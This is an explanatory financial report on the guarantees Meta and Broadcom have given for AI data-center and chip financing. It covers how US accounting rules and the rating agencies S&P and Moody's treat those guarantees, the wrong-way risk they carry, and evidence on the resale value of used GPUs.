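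The $500 billion plan had made little visible progress by early December. Nvidia warned in August that the memorandums might never lead to binding agreements, and no such agreement with any of the six firms appears to have become public since. Reuters found in October that some lenders value the chips below Nvidia's estimate. Those lenders will want to lend less against each chip, charge more, or get more support from Nvidia. Meanwhile, Broadcom had arranged a second guarantee for Anthropic's equipment.

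Nvidia has said only that it may offer the 25% support, so a new chief executive could abandon it without breaking a contract. The same is true of the option to support more capacity in Ohio. But any change to the existing $105 billion of guarantees needs the landlord's written agreement.

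## Why are the guarantees not recorded as debt, and how do rating agencies count them?

Meta records no liability for its Louisiana guarantee because it judges that it probably won't have to pay. It also leaves the Louisiana venture out of its accounts because it judges that it doesn't control the venture. A stricter rule seems to apply to Broadcom's guarantee because Broadcom isn't the tenant of the racks it supports. Even under that rule, Broadcom probably has to record only a small part of the $29 billion on its balance sheet.

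Rating agencies can count a guarantee as debt even if the company's accounts don't. S&P adds Broadcom's guarantee to Broadcom's debt, but it has counted Meta's Louisiana guarantee as zero. Moody's has warned that it might add some debt for guarantees like Meta's.

### Who controls the venture?

A company must consolidate any entity it controls, meaning it includes the entity's assets and debts in its own accounts. Voting rights are a poor guide to who controls an SPV, so US rules use a two-part test. A company must consolidate an SPV if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the SPV's economic performance and also stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the SPV. *Beyond the hype* (Deep Quarry and McKenna, 2026), a joint post by two accounting newsletters, quotes this test from a guide by EY, Meta's auditor.

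Meta seems to meet the part about losses and benefits. It owns 20% of the venture, pays for large cost overruns and could owe up to $28 billion under the guarantee. The accounting therefore depends on whether Meta also meets the part about power.

Meta says it can't direct the decisions that matter most to the venture's results. In its view, those are about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta manages the construction and the property, but it considers that work less important.

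This is more plausible than it may sound. While Meta pays an agreed rent, day-to-day management of the campus has little effect on the venture's income. If Meta leaves, the choice of the next tenant or buyer could change that income by billions of dollars. But Meta alone decides whether to leave, and that decision may have the largest effect.

Jonathan Weil of the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in *Mind The GAAP* (DSHR, 2025), a blog post on hyperscalers' borrowing, was not persuaded by Meta's argument. Weil acknowledges that Blue Owl controls the venture's board, but notes that the test depends on substantive power rather than votes. He also writes that Meta has only said it does not direct the key activities, when the question is whether it could.

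EY accepted Meta's conclusion in its audit for 2025 but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label auditors use for a material issue that required especially difficult judgment. Weil's newspaper called it a "red flag". Deep Quarry and McKenna disagree, because the label doesn't imply that the accounting is wrong or even aggressive. They still think investors should pay attention, since this matter was new for Meta and concerned a specific, unusual transaction. EY's concern was who controls the venture, and its description of the matter doesn't mention Meta's judgment that a guarantee payment isn't probable.

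It isn't clear how much debt Meta would have to add if it consolidated the venture. Deep Quarry and McKenna put it at billions of dollars. But if Blue Owl's funds own Beignet, as Weil also describes it, the bonds are Beignet's debt, not the venture's. Consolidating the venture alone would then add the campus to Meta's balance sheet, and Blue Owl's 80% stake as an outside interest, but not necessarily the $27.3 billion of bonds.

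Ella Karafiat of the accounting office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US companies' financial reporting, discussed AI data center deals at an accounting conference in December 2025. She said that the deals often involve several parties and that companies need to evaluate carefully who has the power and who bears the gains and losses over the life of the entity. She was talking about applying the existing test, not changing it.

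Longport's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* reports that the SEC had sent Meta a letter approving its accounting treatment. This is weak evidence, because Deep Quarry and McKenna mention only the possibility that a company had consulted the SEC privately, and the SEC doesn't publish such requests.

### When future rent counts

A tenant records a lease as a liability when the lease begins. Meta's Louisiana leases begin in 2029, so none of the $12.31 billion of initial rent is on its balance sheet yet. Meta's leases that had not yet begun totaled $182.88 billion at the end of March, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026).

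That delay is an ordinary feature of lease accounting. David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, said the hyperscalers would record the leases once they received the buildings, and that it was not as if they had "avoided a liability through structuring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody's flags $662 billion risk*). But he was talking about leases, and a guarantee may never reach the balance sheet.

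Once a lease begins, the liability includes a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew. Moody's explains in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) that this means a likelihood above 70%. This threshold rarely caused problems when US data center leases ran for 10 to 15 years, because the period companies recorded usually matched how long they expected to use the building.

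At an interest rate of 5.5%, roughly what Meta pays on its own 20-year bonds, four years of rent in Louisiana at $3.1 billion a year would be worth about $11 billion when the leases begin. Twenty years would be worth about $37 billion. So if in 2029 Meta still isn't reasonably certain to renew, about $26 billion of possible rent will stay off its balance sheet.

The four-year term also lets Meta treat the leases as operating leases, according to Weil. Finance leases would make Meta's accounts look more as if it owned the campus and had borrowed to pay for it.

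Moody's thinks companies can justifiably say they aren't reasonably certain to renew. By the time Meta first has to decide, much of the campus's equipment will be near the end of its useful life. Renewing would mean paying for new equipment as well as more rent, and Meta can't know in 2026 what it will want to spend on AI in 2033.

### When a tenant's guarantee counts

Companies have many obligations that depend on uncertain events, such as the outcome of a lawsuit. Meta records a liability for a lawsuit when it believes a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. New Mexico's attorney general intends to seek up to $62.85 billion in penalties from Meta, more than twice the Louisiana threshold, but that alone doesn't make the amount a liability.

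Similarly, a tenant that gives a residual value guarantee in its lease records a liability only if it is probable that the lease will end and that the property will then be worth less than the agreed amount.

Meta made its "not probable" judgment about Louisiana before the El Paso deal, but the same test should give the same result for El Paso because the terms are so similar.

The judgment is easy to defend for now because Meta can't decline to renew a lease that hasn't begun. Moody's considers it reasonable to value such a guarantee at or near zero before the tenant takes over the property, but expects that companies may keep recording nothing for many years after that.

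### The gap between the two tests

A renewal can be too uncertain for Meta to record the rent, but likely enough that Meta doesn't have to record the guarantee either. The range of probabilities where both are true depends on how companies interpret the wording of the accounting rules. Oninvest's *Hyperscalers are hiding some debt in reporting, Moody's has found out*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, gives thresholds of at least 70% for a renewal and more than 50% for a guarantee payment.

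Suppose Meta thinks there is a 60% chance that it will renew all its Louisiana leases in 2033. It leaves out the renewal rent because 60% is below 70%, and it leaves out the guarantee payment because the 40% chance of leaving is below 50%. But Meta must either renew or leave. In the earlier example, where the campus is worth half the threshold in 2033, either choice costs about $12 billion, and Meta would have recorded neither cost.

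Meta would owe nothing under the guarantee if it left and the campus had held its value, so the two bills won't always be this close. The table accounts for that uncertainty, assuming that Meta leaving and the campus losing value are independent events, and that Meta records a guarantee payment only if the chance of both happening is above 50%.

| Chance that Meta renews | Chance that the campus is worth less than the threshold | Does Meta record the renewal rent? | Does Meta record a guarantee payment? |
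|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 50% | No | No |
| 30% | 50% | No | No |
| 30% | 90% | No | Yes |

In the third row, Meta will probably leave, but the chance that it leaves and also owes money is only 35%. The gap can therefore extend to renewal chances well below 50%. The two events probably aren't independent, because a slump would make Meta more likely to leave and the campus less valuable. That would narrow the gap but not close it.

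Weil thinks Meta's position "strains credibility". To accept it, a reader has to believe that Meta lacks the most important powers over the campus, that it might well leave after four years, and that it probably won't have to pay under the guarantee. The table shows that the last two beliefs are compatible, at least on these thresholds. The first doesn't contradict them either, since decisions about remarketing could matter most even if Meta is unlikely to leave.

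A better objection is that accounting can follow the rules and still not be very useful. Gonzales told IFR that Meta's accounting "is not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". He was criticizing the result "under the current rules" and did not accuse Meta of breaking them.

DSHR goes too far in arguing that the campus will become too old for new computers, so Meta is certain to leave before 2041 and certain to pay. Meta might refit the buildings or keep them for less demanding work. Even if it left, it would pay only if the campus was worth less than a threshold that falls every year.

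### Why Broadcom faces a different rule

US accounting rules treat most guarantees more strictly than a tenant's residual value guarantee. According to Moody's, a company that gives an ordinary guarantee has to record it from the start at fair value, which is roughly what an outsider would charge to take on the same promise. That value is above zero even when a payment is unlikely, just as an insurer charges a premium for a house that probably won't burn down.

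According to Moody's, the exception covers guarantees that are part of the guarantor's own lease. Meta recorded nothing when it guaranteed the value of the Louisiana campus. If Broadcom had given that guarantee on Meta's behalf, it would presumably have had to record something immediately. Broadcom's guarantee in Big Sky appears to fall under the ordinary rule because Anthropic is the tenant.

The amount for Big Sky is likely to be modest. Epoch AI estimated that the guarantee is worth at most 2.75 percentage points of interest a year. On $30 billion of senior debt that the SPV repays over five years, that has a present value of about $2.3 billion, or 8% of Broadcom's $29 billion cap. This assumes that all the racks arrive together and discounts future years at the senior notes' 5.75% rate.

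Even under the stricter rule, more than 90% of the maximum would stay off Broadcom's balance sheet. Broadcom would have to record more if a larger loss became probable and it could estimate the amount. 龙 writes that chip companies can give this support without recording any debt. That is probably too simple, although a liability of about $2 billion would be easy to miss beside Broadcom's $66.7 billion of borrowings.

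Because Broadcom signed the guarantee in June 2026, the first balance sheet that could include it is the one for 2 August.

Broadcom might also have to consolidate the SPV that owns the racks. Its guarantee could expose it to significant losses, so consolidation again depends on whether it has power over the SPV's most important decisions. An Apollo company set up the SPV, and Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold only after a default. That makes consolidation less likely, though Broadcom's rights in a default would also count if the most important decisions arise then. In its quarterly report, Broadcom lists its backstops separately from its own borrowings.

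### What the notes leave out

Both companies publish the size of these guarantees, but some details are easy to miss. Meta's report for the third quarter of 2025 stated that its guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations. The descriptions of the guarantee in its next two reports left that out, so someone who reads only the latest report won't learn how long the guarantee lasts.

Meta's notes also leave out the full conditions for a payment, the schedule on which the threshold falls, the threshold for each building, and any estimate of how likely a payment is. "Not probable" could mean a 1% chance or a 49% chance. If Meta had to pay on the full $28 billion threshold and the campus was worth half of that, the expected cost would be $140 million at 1% and almost $7 billion at 49%.

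Moody's wants companies to report material changes in the payment they expect to make, even while it isn't probable that the lease will end. US rules don't require that update. An investor could read much the same note every year while the campus lost value, then see a large liability appear all at once when Meta decided to leave.

Broadcom's filing doesn't name Anthropic as the customer. Bank of America's analysts thought Broadcom might need to disclose more, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*.

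### Why S&P counts Broadcom's guarantee but not Meta's

Rating agencies calculate "adjusted debt", which adds obligations they consider similar to borrowing. They compare this figure with a company's earnings to judge how much more it can safely owe.

S&P did not add the bonds of the Louisiana campus's SPV to Meta's debt, because Meta is free to leave. It wrote that the importance of such a site to a company "is normally a reason to consolidate" the debt, IFR reported. S&P also added nothing for the guarantee, because of the campus's high appraisal. It said it might change this later "regardless of accounting treatment".

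Both decisions are reasonable as long as other companies would want the campus. In a slump, Meta would be more likely to leave, and the campus's appraised value would fall. If the campus were worth 20% less than a $28 billion threshold, the shortfall would be $5.6 billion, and S&P would have good reason to start counting it. S&P's adjustment could therefore increase while Meta's earnings were under pressure.

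IFR also notes that Beignet had hired S&P to analyze the deal. This is normal, since issuers usually pay for their own ratings, but it means S&P wasn't disinterested.

S&P took a stricter view of Broadcom. Its June 2026 note, quoted in Newsquawk's *Broadcom (AVGO) reportedly backs a USD 35bln AI chip order*, called the Big Sky backstop a "debt-like obligation" that would have a "modestly negative impact" on Broadcom's credit. By August, according to 龙, S&P had said it would include the support in adjusted debt.

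Neither account gives the amount S&P adds. Adding the full $29 billion to Broadcom's $66.7 billion of borrowings would increase its debt by 43%. In the quarter to 3 May, Broadcom's operating income before the amortization of acquired intangible assets was about $12.8 billion, or $51 billion at an annual rate. Its debt would rise from 1.3 to 1.9 times that annual figure. Many large companies have more debt relative to their earnings, so "modestly negative" seems fair for one deal.

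If Broadcom's second guarantee for Anthropic is worth about $42 billion, adding it too would raise the ratio to 2.7. That ratio overstates the likely effect, because neither guarantee will reach its peak immediately and Broadcom expects its earnings to grow quickly. But several deals together could affect a rating even if each was manageable by itself.

S&P probably treats Meta and Broadcom differently because of what they have guaranteed. The Louisiana appraisal left a wide margin, while the Big Sky racks cost about as much as the SPV will borrow and will lose value quickly. Even so, the difference makes it harder to compare the companies using S&P's figures. If S&P treats El Paso the same way as Louisiana, Meta's $41 billion of guarantees will add nothing to its adjusted debt, while Broadcom's smaller guarantee may add as much as $29 billion.

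S&P's treatment of Broadcom might also change. According to Longport, Bank of America described it as a preliminary leaning and thought S&P might move to scenario analysis as Broadcom's financing platform grew. S&P would then estimate what Broadcom would have to pay in various bad cases. In the earlier example where the racks lose 40% of their value each year, Broadcom's largest payment was $6.4 billion. Counting that amount would increase its debt by about 10% instead of 43%.

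Neither figure is obviously right. Counting the full cap treats an unlikely payment as if Broadcom already owed it. The scenario figure depends on guesses about the price of used custom chips, and there has never been a large sale of them to check those guesses against.

### What worries Moody's

Moody's normally starts from the company's accounts. If the company has recorded a material liability for a guarantee, Moody's adds that liability to the company's debt. For Big Sky, that might be about $2.3 billion on the estimate above, far less than the full cap.

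Moody's also warned, in a report quoted by 龙, that the main risk for Broadcom is a large number of these deals in a short time. It thought a big increase in contingent obligations would reduce Broadcom's financial flexibility and could weaken its credit, even if its ordinary debt stayed low relative to earnings. It already saw the guarantee as partly offsetting the strengths of Broadcom's business.

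On a call in September, Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, said the company was helping two leading AI labs "bridge the gap" between their cash flow and the investment they need. Hock Tan said Broadcom was considering residual value guarantees for both labs, as SiliconANGLE reported, and described the guarantees as contingent liabilities. That is the correct accounting term, but it doesn't address Moody's concern about how many contingent liabilities one company can take on.

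Meta's accounts include no liability for the guarantee, so Moody's can't start from them. Moody's said in February 2026 that it might make a special adjustment based on the cash it expected Meta to pay, either as rent after a renewal or as a guarantee payment. If it assumed one four-year renewal in Louisiana, it would add about $9 billion to Meta's debt when the leases began, using the same rent and interest rate as before. If it expected Meta to leave, it would add the expected shortfall instead. Adding both for the same years would overstate Meta's debt, because Meta can't renew and leave at the same time.

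Moody's published this view four months after the Louisiana deal. Gonzales told IFR that Meta's February disclosures had prompted it, and that Moody's would consider other deals case by case. Moody's and S&P disagree less than the headlines suggested, since both say they may depart from the accounts. S&P had looked at the Louisiana guarantee and decided it didn't need to do so yet, while Moody's was more concerned that the accounts might never show when a departure was needed.

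A smaller agency, KBRA, suggests analyzing fixed and debt-like obligations, operating and capacity commitments, and contingent support separately. This seems sensible for the $70 billion of guarantees. Meta must pay interest on its bonds whatever happens to AI, but it will owe nothing under the guarantee if it stays at the campus or if the campus keeps its value. Adding the two together would hide that difference, while leaving out the guarantee would ignore a possible bill of many billions of dollars.

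### What the agencies can't see

The agencies can only adjust for guarantees they know about. On 19 October 2026, Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, told a meeting in London that it was "safe to assume" there was more debt "that we are not seeing". He named no companies and gave no estimate, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). He also said he saw no disconnect that required immediate rating changes.

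Habib was probably not thinking of the guarantees in the $70 billion, since Meta and Broadcom have published the amounts and S&P has analyzed deals by both companies. His remark gives more reason to worry about support that a company provides through a joint venture or SPV whose debt S&P doesn't rate. According to EconoTimes, he had said earlier that some AI-related obligations might not appear in companies' public disclosures or in the deals that S&P rates.

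## Why do bond investors worry, and are they right to?

Bond investors worry mainly that the guarantees will fall due when the companies that gave them are least able to pay. They have good reason to worry about Broadcom, because it sells chips to the customer whose rent it guarantees, but less reason to worry about Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising. Either company could probably pay its part of the $70 billion even in a slump, but Broadcom has since given another large guarantee.

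Bond investors were worried about AI well before August. In a Bank of America survey from February 2026, 23% of investment-grade investors named an AI bubble as their top concern, up from 9% in December, according to Bloomberg's *‘AI Bubble’ Becomes Credit’s Biggest Scare, BofA Survey Shows* (2026). Patterson and Mallaby, in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, mention a later survey by the same bank in which almost 40% of fund managers saw the hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in debt markets. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so their percentages don't show a trend.

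### Engineering for a better rating

According to 龙, Mariya Entina of DoubleLine told Bloomberg that these deals are like gaming the system to get the highest possible ratings. She objects that financial engineering hides financial reality.

Karoui makes a milder version of the argument for the bond manager PIMCO in *The Credit Market Lens*. When ordinary bonds pay little extra yield, investors and bankers tend to invent products that pay more, using leverage, complexity and "ratings arbitrage", which means arranging debt so that its rating makes it look safer than it is. Karoui thinks most examples are small and sees a reason for caution, not a coming crisis. PIMCO has itself invested in such products. Its funds put about $18 billion into the debt of Meta's Louisiana campus and had sold about half of it at a profit by late October 2026, according to *AI's financial engineering could turn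 a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026).

John Lloyd of Janus Henderson replies that the companies are trying to finance these obligations, not hide them. He is right that they aren't hidden, since Meta and Broadcom publish the amounts. But this doesn't answer Entina, because a company can disclose a guarantee and still get a better rating than its risks deserve.

The A+ rating on the Louisiana bonds looks fair, because Meta would bear most of any fall in the campus's value. Meta's own rating is more open to question, since S&P adds neither the bonds nor the guarantee to Meta's debt. Entina's objection therefore matters more to owners of Meta's ordinary bonds than to owners of the Louisiana bonds. The objection is weaker for Broadcom, whose guarantee S&P does count.

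### Long debt on chips of unknown life

Jeffrey Gundlach compared Nvidia's $500 billion plan to selling 30-year bonds backed by warehouses of bananas. The Next Web reported his criticism alongside two statements from the plan's backers. KKR's chief executives said computing needs "long-duration capital", and Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, said software updates extend their useful life. A long loan against the chips is safe only if Huang is right about their useful life.

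Gundlach's objection to financing short-lived chips with long-term debt doesn't apply to the $70 billion, because the long bonds pay for Meta's buildings and the loans for Broadcom's chips last about five years. The Next Web says the real question is whether a chip is still worth lending against in its seventh year, but Anthropic should have repaid the Big Sky lenders by then. The objection would apply to Nvidia's platforms if they offered much longer loans, and Nvidia hasn't said how long those loans will last.

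### More complicated than an ordinary bond

Brian Gelfand of TCW says judging these deals is far more complicated than judging ordinary investment-grade lending. He also thinks their risk of a rare but very large loss is high because the guarantees are off the balance sheet.

An investor who lends directly to Broadcom mainly has to judge whether Broadcom will keep earning enough to repay its debt. A Big Sky lender also has to judge whether Anthropic might stop paying its rent, whether used TPUs might sell for too little, and how likely these two risks and a fall in Broadcom's earnings are to happen at the same time.

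Many lenders seem to avoid estimating what used chips will sell for. Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* describes loans to one borrower against the same kind of chips, with interest rates up to 3.25 percentage points apart. The rates depended on the end customers' credit and the length of their contracts, and hardly at all on the chips' likely resale price. That is a sensible way to lend when nobody knows the resale price. But a guarantor has to pay when that price is too low, so its main risk is one that lenders have studied less than customers' credit or contracts.

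SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* describes lenders as still learning, with almost no interest in loans other than the standard five-year deal backed by a hyperscaler. It warns that the hyperscalers can't back trillions of dollars of computing.

Investors can ask for simpler or safer deals. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, writes that credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished projects, stronger leases and more collateral protection. Brill manages bonds at Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

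### Cheap in a boom, expensive in a bust

The research firm CreditSights calls Nvidia's proposed guarantees procyclical, meaning they could make both booms and busts more extreme. In a boom, customers pay their rent and used chips sell well, so a guarantee costs almost nothing. This encourages chip companies to give more guarantees, and their customers buy more chips on credit. In a bust, more customers default, more used chips come up for sale at once, and the guarantors owe more.

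Lloyd thinks the guarantors would have to pay only in extreme conditions. In his view, growth in the use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, would have to collapse, and he sees no sign of that. Other supporters expect demand for chips to exceed supply for years. They also point out that borrowers repay the loans in full over time, so a guarantee's potential cost shrinks, and that the risk of obsolete technology falls on large companies with the cash to absorb it. Critics answer that a downturn would trigger the guarantees and reduce chip companies' profits at the same time.

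Lloyd is probably right that Broadcom would have to make a very large payment only in a slump. If Anthropic failed because a competitor took its customers, somebody would still want the computing power, and Broadcom might owe little. But Anthropic could default without an industry collapse, because it needs its revenue to keep growing to afford its TPU leases.

### Wrong-way risk in numbers

Wrong-way risk is the risk that a guarantee falls due when its guarantor is least able to pay. In an invented example, a chipmaker has guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a customer with a 5% chance of defaulting.

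| | Default has nothing to do with the AI market | Default comes only in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the debt that the hardware covers | 70% | 30% |
| Shortfall the chipmaker pays | $8.7 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Expected cost (5% of the shortfall) | $0.44 billion | $1.02 billion |

The expected cost more than doubles, although a default is no more likely. If the chipmaker normally generates $14 billion of free cash a quarter, roughly what Broadcom did in mid-2026, it could cover $8.7 billion in about two months. If a slump halved its cash flow, it would need almost nine months to cover $20.3 billion.

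An investor who uses average hardware values can miss this. If there is a 10% chance of a slump and half of all slumps lead to a default, the chance of default is still 5%. Averaged over good times and bad, the hardware would cover 66% of the debt, which would put the expected cost at $0.49 billion. The true expected cost is still $1.02 billion, because the customer defaults only in slumps, when the hardware covers less of the debt.

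In the Chicago Booth article, Stefan Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that backed complex debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The insurers' guarantees were also weakest in the conditions that triggered them. In Hepp's stress test of the whole AI financing system, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value, and credit losses reach $60 billion to $140 billion. The debt he maps totals a little over $1 trillion, so lenders would lose roughly 6% to 13% of it. He expects private-credit funds and similar investors to take most of the permanent losses, and banks to lose much less than in 2008.

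### What used chips rent and sell for

In 2026 used Nvidia chips were worth far more than most people had expected. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most observers before late 2025 thought rents for the H100 generation would drop sharply once newer Blackwell chips arrived. But by spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

The table shows several measures of hourly GPU rent in 2026. The March figure is for a one-year rental, the type of price Nvidia has cited as evidence. The others come from Tunguz (2026); EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026); and 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%，直线折旧在AI加速器市场明显失效* (2026), which uses figures from the data firm Silicon Data.

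| Chip | Month | Rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (launched 2022) | March | $2.35 | One-year rental |
| H100 | October | $2.74 | Index of transactions |
| H100 | October | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| Blackwell chips | April | $4.08 | Rental price |
| B200 (a Blackwell chip) | August | $5.50 to $5.80 | Silicon Data |
| B200 | November | $9.52 | Implied price |

The sources disagree too much to combine these figures into one series. Tunguz writes that the April price was 48% higher than 60 days earlier, which implies about $2.76 in February, while Silicon Data puts the B200 at just under $5 in January. 金融界 reports a rise of 50% to 80% from January to August, but its own prices imply 10% to 20%. Still, every source that compares prices over several months of 2026 shows a rise.

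The years before that are less reassuring. Barkr, which publishes an index of resale prices, found that by March 2026 hourly H100 rents had fallen 60% to 70% from their 2024 peak, even though AI use grew throughout that period. Lloyd's argument therefore misses that chips can lose value while use keeps growing, if supply catches up or better chips arrive.

Resale prices held up better than rents. Barkr's quality-adjusted price index was 18% higher in March 2026 than in July 2024. According to Silicon Data, a B200 about a year old sold for 158% of its launch price in September. Used chips usually sell for more than they did new only because buyers can't get enough new ones, so a lender can't count on that premium lasting.

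Silicon Data also found that older A100s and H100s were worth far more than their value under standard accounting. Any resale price for a six-year-old A100 would exceed that value, because a five-year straight-line schedule puts it at zero.

Longer records show how far chip prices can fall. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on very cheap used chips, gives eBay prices for two of them. By March 2026, the V100 had lost 99.4% of its value in just under eight years, which works out to an average of about 48% a year. One version of the A100 had lost 84.2% in just under six years, or about 27% a year.

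If Big Sky's racks lost value like the A100, the junior lenders would absorb nearly all the loss after a default. If they lost value like the V100, Broadcom would owe up to about $9.5 billion, assuming the same steady repayments as in the earlier estimates. Chips also lose value faster as they age, according to the paper, which helps Broadcom because the lenders are owed most in the early years.

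Sellers may not get these prices for a large batch. One marketplace for used GPUs opened only in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). Some high prices come from places where a US lender can't sell. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June, five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price on China's black market after the crackdown.

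None of these prices is for a TPU. TPUs have far fewer possible buyers, so Nvidia's record probably overstates what the Big Sky racks would fetch in a forced sale.

### How long the chips stay useful

Chips rarely wear out within five years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that cloud companies retired several older Nvidia models after seven to nine years, and not because they had stopped working. At one US supercomputing center, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s each year. The much higher rate of 9% that people often quote comes from a Meta paper that counted interruptions to a training run, most of which didn't require a new chip.

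A chip can earn less each year even if it still works, and Zeoli argues that most of its earnings come early. The investor Michael Burry made a related objection in November 2025, when he accused the hyperscalers of assuming that chips last five or six years and so understating depreciation by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028.

CoreWeave's experience is evidence against him. It signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, and re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. CoreWeave needs lenders to believe that old chips stay valuable, but the contract it signed is still better evidence than a forecast.

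Huang went further in October 2026, claiming that Nvidia's chips last at least eight years and that the risk of lending against them is "the lowest of any asset", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia's AI chips carry "the lowest" risk*. Nothing in the price record supports that comparison, since it shows chips losing 84% of their value in six years, and government bonds don't fall that much.

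Big Sky's lenders don't need the chips to last eight years, because they would be repaid even if the racks were worthless after three, as long as Anthropic kept paying. If Anthropic defaulted at that point, Broadcom would owe about $13 billion. But a customer paying full rent for obsolete chips would have more reason to try to renegotiate, so a short useful life could make a default more likely.

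### Whether demand will last

In April, Tunguz reported a Bank of America forecast that demand for computing would exceed supply through 2029. If the forecast is right, Anthropic will have repaid more than half of Big Sky's senior debt before the shortage ends. Demand also held up after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of AI models, and 金融界 notes that prices kept rising.

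A shortage doesn't prove customers can afford what they have ordered. AI companies pay for some of their computing with money from investors and lenders, who could stop providing it. Schmedders cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. If Gartner is even roughly right, some tenants won't be able to pay, or some owners will have to accept lower rents.

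Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could affect the guarantees in two ways. Hepp lists the July release of a strong Chinese model among the events that could weaken demand for paid AI capacity. Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that such models keep older Nvidia chips useful. It estimates that the cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one.

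Open-weight models might take customers from Anthropic and also give other companies a reason to rent the chips. A guarantor of Nvidia chips would then face the opposite of wrong-way risk, because the hardware would hold its value when the customer failed. Broadcom would benefit less unless many more companies learned to run such models on TPUs.

### Lucent's loans to its customers

Telecom equipment makers took a similar risk in the late 1990s. Lucent, one of the largest, wanted to sell to new phone and internet companies that couldn't easily borrow. By September 2000 it had committed about $8 billion in loans to customers and guarantees of their debts, or 28% of that year's revenue.

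Many of those customers then failed. Winstar, to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion, filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. Other customers stopped buying equipment, and Lucent's annual revenue fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $12 billion in 2002. This was an example of wrong-way risk, because the customers' debts went bad while Lucent's own sales were falling.

Broadcom's position is similar in size. Its $29 billion guarantee equals about 25% of the $115 billion in AI chip revenue it expects in fiscal 2027. With the October deal, its guarantees would equal about 62% of that revenue. Its promise to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion resembles Lucent's loans even more closely, because Broadcom lacks a senior lender's claim on the racks. But the loan and the guarantees can't all reach their maximum at the same time, because Anthropic would use the loan to pay rent,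 and the rent repays the guaranteed debt.

The comparison is flawed in other ways too. Lucent generated hardly any cash even in the boom, while Broadcom generates a great deal. Much of the fiber-optic cable laid then sat unused for years, whereas customers are waiting for AI chips. But fiber eventually became indispensable, as Hepp points out, and many of its first owners still went bankrupt. AI could also succeed while some of the companies that borrowed to build it fail.

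### Could the guarantors pay?

The table compares each company's maximum exposure with its cash and a year of cash flow. Meta's cash flow is for 2025. Broadcom's is four times its cash flow for the quarter to 2 August 2026, and Nvidia's is twice its cash flow for the six months to July. The figure for Broadcom's second guarantee assumes about $42 billion of senior debt.

| Guarantor | Maximum guarantees | Cash or securities | Yearly cash flow | Guarantees as a share of yearly cash flow |
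|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $41 billion | $57.8 billion | $116 billion | 35% |
| Broadcom, Big Sky only | $29 billion | $19.6 billion | $55 billion | 53% |
| Broadcom, with the October deal | about $71 billion | $19.6 billion | $55 billion | about 130% |
| Nvidia (not in the $70 billion) | $108.5 billion | $56.6 billion | $149 billion | 73% |

Broadcom's cash flow figure is after capital spending, while the other two are before it. The difference matters for Meta because the hyperscalers are spending more on construction than their businesses bring in. Brill expects their combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029.

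Mallaby points out that hyperscalers such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon entered the boom with very little debt. According to Brill, hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion.

If Broadcom's cash flow fell by 57%, roughly as much as Lucent's revenue did, it would still generate about $24 billion a year. In the slump example, it would owe $20.3 billion on Big Sky, or about ten months of that reduced cash flow. It would owe about $50 billion on both guarantees at their peak, or more than two years of that cash flow, while also servicing $66.7 billion of its own borrowings. Its cash flow could fall further than this, because cash flow often falls faster than revenue.

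### Meta's buildings and Broadcom's chips

A slump in AI would hurt Meta less than Broadcom. Advertisers would still pay Meta, and it could cut the construction spending that uses up its cash. It also can't owe anything under the guarantees until about 2032, by which time Brill expects the hyperscalers to be generating spare cash again. On the repayment schedule assumed earlier, Meta's maximum exposure should have fallen from $41 billion to about $36 billion by the time it could first leave both campuses. If each campus was then worth half its guaranteed value, Meta would owe about $18 billion, or roughly two months of its 2025 cash flow. A deep recession that reduced both advertising and demand for AI at once would hurt Meta more.

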